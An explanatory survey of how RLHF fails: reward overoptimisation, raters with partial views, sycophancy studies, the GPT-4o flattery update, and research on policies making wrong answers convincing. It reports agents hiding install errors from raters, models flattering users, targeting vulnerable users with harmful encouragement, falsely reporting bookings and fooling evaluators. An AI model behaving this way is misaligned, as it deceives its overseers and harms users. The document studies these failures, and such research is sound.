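*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains the results by distinguishing types of Goodhart effect. In "regressional" Goodhart, optimisation selects for random error in the proxy score. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, this alone could not make the gold score fall, because part of every gain in the proxy score would reflect better quality. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to "extremal" Goodhart, in which the policy moves into a region where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy rewards length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the gold score fell because error and success were not independent, since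 the open reward models they examined showed little sign of heavy tails.

"Causal" Goodhart arises when a feature of an answer and its quality share a cause. Informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. In "adversarial" Goodhart, a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas might fail for more capable models that could.

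Collecting new comparisons during training should delay the decline. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. This prediction rests on simplifying assumptions that the researchers did not test, including that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every round.

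### What a synthetic judge can show about people

The researchers treated the gold judge's verdicts as the truth, so their experiment could not measure what happens when the judge is wrong. They name this as their main limitation.

In one example from the experiment, a policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy chose among its answers. Out of 10 answers, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. Out of 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. This fits the experiment's definition of over-optimisation. Out of 30,000, the proxy chose a wordy sentence about potholes, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, so the experiment's measure ranked this wrong answer above the correct one.

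Real raters also differ from the gold judge in ways that could make over-optimisation worse or milder. The gold judge and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared some errors. Human raters would notice some faults that none of these models penalised, and the policy's true decline might then begin sooner. But people can change their minds when a policy starts behaving strangely, whereas the gold judge's scoring rule was fixed.

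Later tests extended the formulas to other methods but still used a model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic curve, so over-optimisation persisted without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

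Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Under their theory, the KL distance that developers let the policy move should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number roughly doubles the distance worth using. In one version of the experiment, they randomised the judge's choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of the labels. These random errors slowed learning, but the best achievable gold score still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way, with a slightly worse curve fit. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

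### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also approve of bad work without misjudging anything they see, simply because they don't see enough. Someone who rates an AI agent's work on a computer may see a log or a final message but not the state of the machine. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. In their model, feedback arises as follows:

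1. The agent acts, which produces a sequence of events s with a true value G(s).
2. The rater sees only O(s), the observable part of those events.
3. The rater forms a belief B about what happened, which gives a probability to every sequence that could have led to that observation.
4. The rater judges the work by its average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

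Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the policy that scores highest by this measure is the one whose work looks best to the rater. They assume that the more valuable raters believe an option to be, the more likely they are to choose it. This assumption is generous to the raters, and the researchers expect real problems to be at least as bad.

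They then define two errors. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. Averaging these over everything a policy does gives two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy, which here is the best policy by true value:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a larger average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the rater.
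- Overjustification means that the policy has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference policy but achieves less true value.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for Nvidia's graphics processors. The rater sees a log of the output. The agent can skip CUDA or try to install it. If it tries, any error message appears in the log unless the agent adds a short command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

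In a hypothetical example, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10 and skipping it is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because hidden errors are harder to repair. The installation succeeds half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so they value the work at −0.5.

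| Agent's behaviour | Average true value | Average value as the rater sees it | Average overestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with errors visible | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 2.5 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Training favours hiding errors, a case of deceptive inflation, because it looks best to the rater even though installing normally is actually best. With these values, training stops favouring this only if raters suspect a hidden failure behind more than 80% of silent logs. In small simulations with a synthetic rater, Lang and colleagues found that the policy switched to installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

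By definition, a policy shows deceptive inflation if training favours behaviour that leaves raters with false beliefs, whether or not the policy intends to mislead them. Lang and colleagues cite experiments with human raters by Wen and colleagues that point to the same effect.

Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and by default the log shows only errors. A silent log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The agent can prove that it succeeded by switching on detailed logging, but this fills the log with text that the rater would rather not read. Suppose a success is worth 10, the clutter reduces that by 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of meaning success, they expect a value of 5 from the silent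 success and 8 from the cluttered one. Training then favours the clutter even though it makes the work worse, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation, deceptive inflation and overjustification cover every case in which raters' limited view makes training favour the wrong policy. A policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best to them. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. In the CUDA example it is only half a point, but it would be much larger if a hidden failure did serious damage.

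### Modelling what raters believe

These failures arise partly because standard RLHF assumes that raters know what actually happened. When a log shows no errors, a rater may approve because they believe the task succeeded, and the reward model is then trained to reward what the system actually did, even if it failed. A learning algorithm with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs could correct for this.

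Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their installation examples, using synthetic raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that the feedback would not determine which policy was best. In the remaining case, the policy kept hiding errors. A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the agent discards error messages, so raters' feedback can't be used to determine whether they value both kinds of success equally. A reward that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors fits the ratings as well as the true one does.

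Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further. It proposes modelling what raters believe about an AI system's behaviour and using that model to infer what they value. Suppose that raters judge programs, some of which have security holes. They are certain that a program has a hole when they see a security warning, and think there is a 10% chance of one when they don't. If they score programs without a warning 1.8 points higher on average, other things being equal, then a difference of 90 percentage points in their belief changes the score by 1.8 points, so a hole lowers it by 2 points. The learner can then deduct 2 points for every hole it detects, including those no rater would have noticed. Standard RLHF would learn to deduct points for warnings, so a policy could earn a higher reward by suppressing them.

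The calculation works because the raters' beliefs vary. If they never saw a warning and always assumed a 10% chance of a hole, their ratings would be the same whether the penalty for a hole was 2 points or 200. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a model of raters' beliefs is complete, meaning that feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the values that matter. Nobody could write down such a model exactly, so they suggest building one from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model), which may already represent many of the things people notice and care about.

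This would require a lot of information that ordinary ratings don't contain. Developers would have to know what each rater saw and what they concluded from it, and two raters may draw different conclusions from the same log. People also don't form beliefs about the entire state of a computer, so a model of their beliefs would have to focus on the features that affect their judgement. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this model cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, if the feedback leaves no ambiguity to begin with.

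The learner must also know the facts that the raters missed. It cannot use the knowledge that a hole subtracts 2 points unless it can tell which programs have one. A language model may have this information in its internal activity, but extracting it is the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed with the guarded diamond. If developers solved that problem, they could also show raters where the holes are, and would then have much less need to model what raters believe without that information. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the policy about what they cannot see, but this helps only if training has not also taught the policy to give reassuring answers.

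## Agreement and flattery learned from feedback

Agreeing with people is an easy way to win their approval. Sycophancy means saying what the user or rater wants to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. In ordinary English, the word also suggests insincerity for personal gain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that this sense assumes human motives. They identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy in language models, and criticise researchers for not asking how people perceive the answers.

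### Politeness, deference and sycophancy

Politeness changes an answer's wording but not its substance. An assistant that thanks a beginner for sharing a poem and then tells her the rhymes are forced is being polite. It is being sycophantic if it calls the poem ready to publish because she said she wrote it.

Three short exchanges show where the definition is easy to apply and where it isn't. In one, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers Canberra. When the user says that doesn't sound right, the assistant apologises and changes its answer to Sydney. The new answer is sycophantic because the user gave no reason for the change.

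In another case, the assistant says that a museum closes at six. The user, who is standing outside, replies that the closing time on the door sign is five, and the assistant accepts the correction. It gives way to an objection here too, but the sign is better evidence than whatever the assistant learned in training.

In the last exchange, a user who has kept a friend waiting out of spite writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the assistant replies, "You did what's right for you." The reply contradicts the user, but many people in that position hope to hear it. The example is adapted from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which calls this behaviour social sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Social sycophancy is harder to measure than agreement with false statements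 because there is no fact to check the reply against.

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by varying what the user seems to believe or want, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether the assistant's answer changes. An assistant that tells every user that Sydney is the capital of Australia is ignorant rather than sycophantic. An assistant that says it booked a flight when the booking failed also gives the user welcome news, but that is a false report about its own work and doesn't depend on the user's opinions.

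### What raters and reward models favour

In an early demonstration, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave RLHF-trained models multiple-choice questions in which users introduced themselves as holding some view, for example on politics or philosophy. The models tended to choose answers that matched the user's view. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often backed down from a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

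To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models to be helpful. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

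Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response was chosen, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement with the user might shift the odds between two otherwise equal responses from 50/50 to 56/44.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with sycophantic answers. To make the sycophantic answers as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic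 answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers who chose between sycophantic answers and corrections with explanations also usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not expressed the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Their errors therefore show that a convincing falsehood can persuade people with no stake in it, but are weak evidence of how much people enjoy being told they are right.

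### What is present before RLHF

Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. As training went on, the model more often gave biased praise and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already somewhat sycophantic at the start, so earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers instead used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

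More recent evidence suggests that sycophancy has several sources. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. These ranged from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the released assistants. All the base models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt. This may be because text that asserts something usually goes on to agree with it.

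Base models rarely gave up an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version did. Post-training includes imitating good answers as well as training on preferences, so the result doesn't show that training on preferences caused this behaviour. If the example answers include apologetic replies to complaints, a model could learn to back down by imitating them.

### How a small preference grows

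Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a learned reward makes sycophancy more common. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the answer's learned reward, and let β be the weight of the KL penalty. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^{r/β} and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rate of agreement therefore changes by

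$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. Sycophancy increases if the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^{r/β} than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

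If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer a lead of 0.24 points. If every agreeing answer has this lead over every correcting one, the theory implies the following rates of agreement after training.

| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Agreement if it started at 30% | Agreement if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 2.6% |
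| 0.1 | 83% | 10% |

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with a false belief, training can thus produce a policy that agrees with it most of the time. The effect is much smaller if the starting policy rarely agrees, because training then has few such answers to reinforce.

With strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the average. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can therefore increase sycophancy, even if corrections score better on average.

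Shapira and colleagues trace the reward to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. It depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If raters chose agreement 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds would still favour correction.

Balancing the political views in the data wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement. Raters who favour answers that match the user's beliefs will reward opposite answers for users on opposite sides, and the reward model can learn from both to score agreement highly.

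The researchers tested the theory with publicly available reward models. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of n responses, increasing n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Training can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, which may help explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

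They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it is 0.24 points, exactly the lead that agreeing answers had. This penalty would keep the rate of agreement at its starting level of 30% rather than reducing it to zero.

To use the penalty, developers need prompts on which they know the user is wrong, and a program that can detect agreement. Agreement may be implicit in what an answer leaves out, and a policy could learn to endorse the user's beliefs in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

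### Paid annotators and users

Feedback can come from annotators, whom a developer pays to judge answers, or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down during their own conversations. Annotators can follow instructions about accuracy and usefulness and usually have nothing at stake in an answer, while a user may be judging a reply about their own marriage or business idea. But developers get users' clicks free and in large numbers, and users sometimes know things an annotator doesn't, such as whether the advice worked.

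Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to mark down an answer that corrects it. Annotators did both jobs for the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, rating answers in their own conversations with models.

A model also has more information about its rater when users do the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what earns high ratings from annotators in general. A conversation with a user contains clues about that particular person.

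Williams and colleagues studied the consequences with users simulated by other language models. Over several rounds, they retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, on these users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, they asked political questions and rewarded strong agreement. The model learned to encourage the harmful plans and endorse even extreme opinions, usually within a few rounds.

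The researchers then made only some of the therapy users reward harmful support. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to give them harmful support and everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that the model targeted these users even without being told they were gullible.

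Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no differently from the original. Making safety data up to 75% of the training mix improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a flight-booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from falsely reporting success but led it to talk users out of booking.

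These experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users. They don't show that real users would give such feedback, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The model had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, but similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

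OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users.

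Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't publish a comparison with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change user feedback caused.

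Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests (trials that compare two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. Because users' approval had also helped train the model, the A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem.

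By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

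OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It did not say it would stop using feedback from users.

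### People prefer assistants that affirm them

The A/B test result fits what Cheng and colleagues found when they studied people's responses to sycophancy. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, 11,587 questions and statements about personal matters. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure is apparently a difference in percentage points, because it includes posts on which the human rate was zero.

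| Material | How often models affirmed the user's actions |
|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 48% more than humans, whose rate was 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% of cases |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 47% of cases |

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either an affirming or a disapproving reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that was either affirming or disapproving.

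After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those the model had affirmed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

People nevertheless rated the quality of affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to return to it. In one experiment, participants who thought a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had, but its effect on their judgement of the conflict did not differ between the groups.

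This is direct evidence that users can rate a worse answer more highly, and a developer who trained on such ratings would reward that answer. But the experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. The study measured the models' behaviour and its effects on people, but did not test which training step caused the behaviour.

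### Sycophancy in 2026 models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. For newer ones, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own documentation. An automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 a score of 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit involved about 4,000 investigations per model, but the published averages have no error margins.

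Anthropic's audit counts unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could score low and still tend to back down under pressure. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection names an alternative answer, most post-trained open models abandon firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

One correction may not work for every kind of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers looked much alike, and a classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time. But the three kinds were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the 14th layer onwards. This may partly reflect differences between the situations, but it suggests that developers should check whether a correction for one kind also reduces the others.

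Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by penalizing agreement when selecting among answers, but they didn't use the penalty to train a policy. It is unclear whether targeted training can reduce sycophancy without losing other benefits of preference training, and Shapira and colleagues leave that question to future work. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 doesn't settle it either, because successive models differ in many ways.

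A fair test would also need to measure whether the model still accepts good corrections. An assistant that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resisting baseless objections about Canberra, but it would also reject the valid correction from the person outside the museum and keep saying that the museum closes at six.

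## Convincing raters that failed work succeeded

A policy can also win approval by making failed work look like a success. OpenAI described an early case in 2017, from experiments that trained simulated robots using people's choices between video clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters could not judge from a flat picture how far the hand was from the object. Extra raters would have seen the same picture and made the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

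### What "fooling the raters" can mean

OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators". People use phrases like this for three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output fools raters | Failed outputs that raters accepted, and a way to establish failure without relying on those raters |
| Training makes the output more likely to fool raters | A comparison of the policy before and after training, by raters who don't know which version they are judging |
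| The system aims to fool raters | Signs that it can tell real success from apparent success, and chooses its output for what raters will believe |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right, can rise after training even if the policy has become no more persuasive. A policy that improves at a task will probably fix its obvious mistakes first, leaving the ones that are hard to spot. Comparing only tasks that the policy fails both before and after training reduces this problem.

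The robot hand clearly fooled its raters, and training must have produced the behaviour, because the robot began with random movements. To test whether the policy aimed to deceive, the researchers could have moved the camera and given the policy its new position. The policy would have moved the hand back between the camera and the object if it aimed to look successful. If it had merely learned to hold the hand in a certain spot, it would have left it there, and raters would have seen the gap. OpenAI did not report such a test.

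### Summaries that copied the text

Raters can also reward something developers don't want without believing anything false. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four summaries. After 60,000 of these judgements, the model copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

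The raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news. But they preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences of the text to the trained model 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% of the time on news.

Some of this approval was deserved, because sentences copied from the source are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind of text and found that the trained model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate human summaries did so in only 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries, and it often mixed up names. The researchers instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying.

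Raters preferred copied text to summaries that people had written, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked whether sentences were copied, because that is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. They admit that they failed to detect and penalise this habit during the experiment. On Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the raters' choice among four summaries 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They also used the same pool of raters to train and evaluate the model, which they call "perilous" because a model that exploits the raters' quirks will then score well.

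### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The raters' shortcut did little harm to accuracy in that experiment because copied sentences are usually true. Wen and colleagues studied tasks on which shortcuts can fail, to test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. They called this effect "unintended sophistry". "Unintended" means that the developers did not ask for misleading answers, and leaves open whether the model has any intentions.

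In the reading task, a policy built on the open model Llama-2-7B got a question about a passage and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. One answer was right, as established by three to five people with no time limit, and the other was the wrong answer people chose most often when they tried the question. In the programming task, a policy built on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

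The researchers trained the policies on three reward signals:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.
- For programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated the way raters checked programs.

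The raters were reasonably skilled. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 raters for the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had tried out 45 candidates for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

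| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

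Correctness barely increased in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the increase in those rates does not come from the policy fixing its obvious mistakes.

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged its answers more than half the time. Their approval rate rose by only 6 points while their error rate rose by almost 16, so they must also have become worse at recognising right answers. If the share of right answers had stayed the same, then out of every hundred answers, raters would have accepted about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer right ones. By the same calculation, practically all the extra approval in programming went to wrong programs.

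Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible raters could not have produced these results. However, with only ten programmers, the increase in their mistakes was barely statistically significant. The raters did not become lazier either. They used the full three minutes to read answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more.

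### How the wrong answers convinced people

The reading policy made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, each argument defended the same answer throughout, and the mistakes were subtler. In one case, the policy supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

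The wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The code became harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on their tests. In one example, a rater rejected the earlier policy's program, which passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests, but the later policy's program was accepted even though it passed only 26.8%.

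Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the policies only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. On 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose and approval either rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. The reading policy's arguments were mostly unconvincing, because it had not been rewarded for arguing well, and raters often said they were unsure. This is good evidence that the other rewards made wrong answers more convincing, because reinforcement learning on correctness did not have the same effect.

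### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted online in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that serious flaws in the training produced much of the result. The machine learning conference ICLR included a version in its 2026 blog track. They accept that optimising human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how far ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings leads models to act on that incentive.

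They had planned to build on the work, and noticed something odd when they reran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but their trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions. The code showed two likely reasons:

- The reward model never saw the story. It scored the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.
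- The policy saw only the beginning of the story, cut to 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough information to settle the question.

A policy in this position mostly has to guess, and its reward model cannot penalise a wrong guess, so it can increase its reward almost only by arguing more persuasively. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 could take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the limit chosen was less than an eighth of that.

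Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1 because it could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Their new prompts describe a checker that helps the rater by marking which of the policy's quotations match the story word for word. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened and withheld the story as before.

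| Run | Story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | About 52% before training, 50% after |
| New model and prompts | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Close to chance (50%) after training |
| New model and prompts | Shown in full to both | 49% before training, 72% after |

An appendix to the critique reports that the last run improved from 36% to 70%. On either set of figures, training on a learned reward taught the policy to answer correctly when both models had access to the evidence.

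Chandna and colleagues go too far in concluding that the missing story was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, which they define as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy. By that definition, the hacking had already disappeared in the run where the story was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have removed it. Chandna and colleagues didn't test which, and argue that the original result is fragile in either case. But accuracy in the original study had fallen by only about two points, and Wen and colleagues' main claim was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. Accuracy also stayed near chance in the new run without the story. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, so it is unknown whether the model's arguments in that run became more convincing to people.

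They also reran only one of the three reward settings. Each long run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

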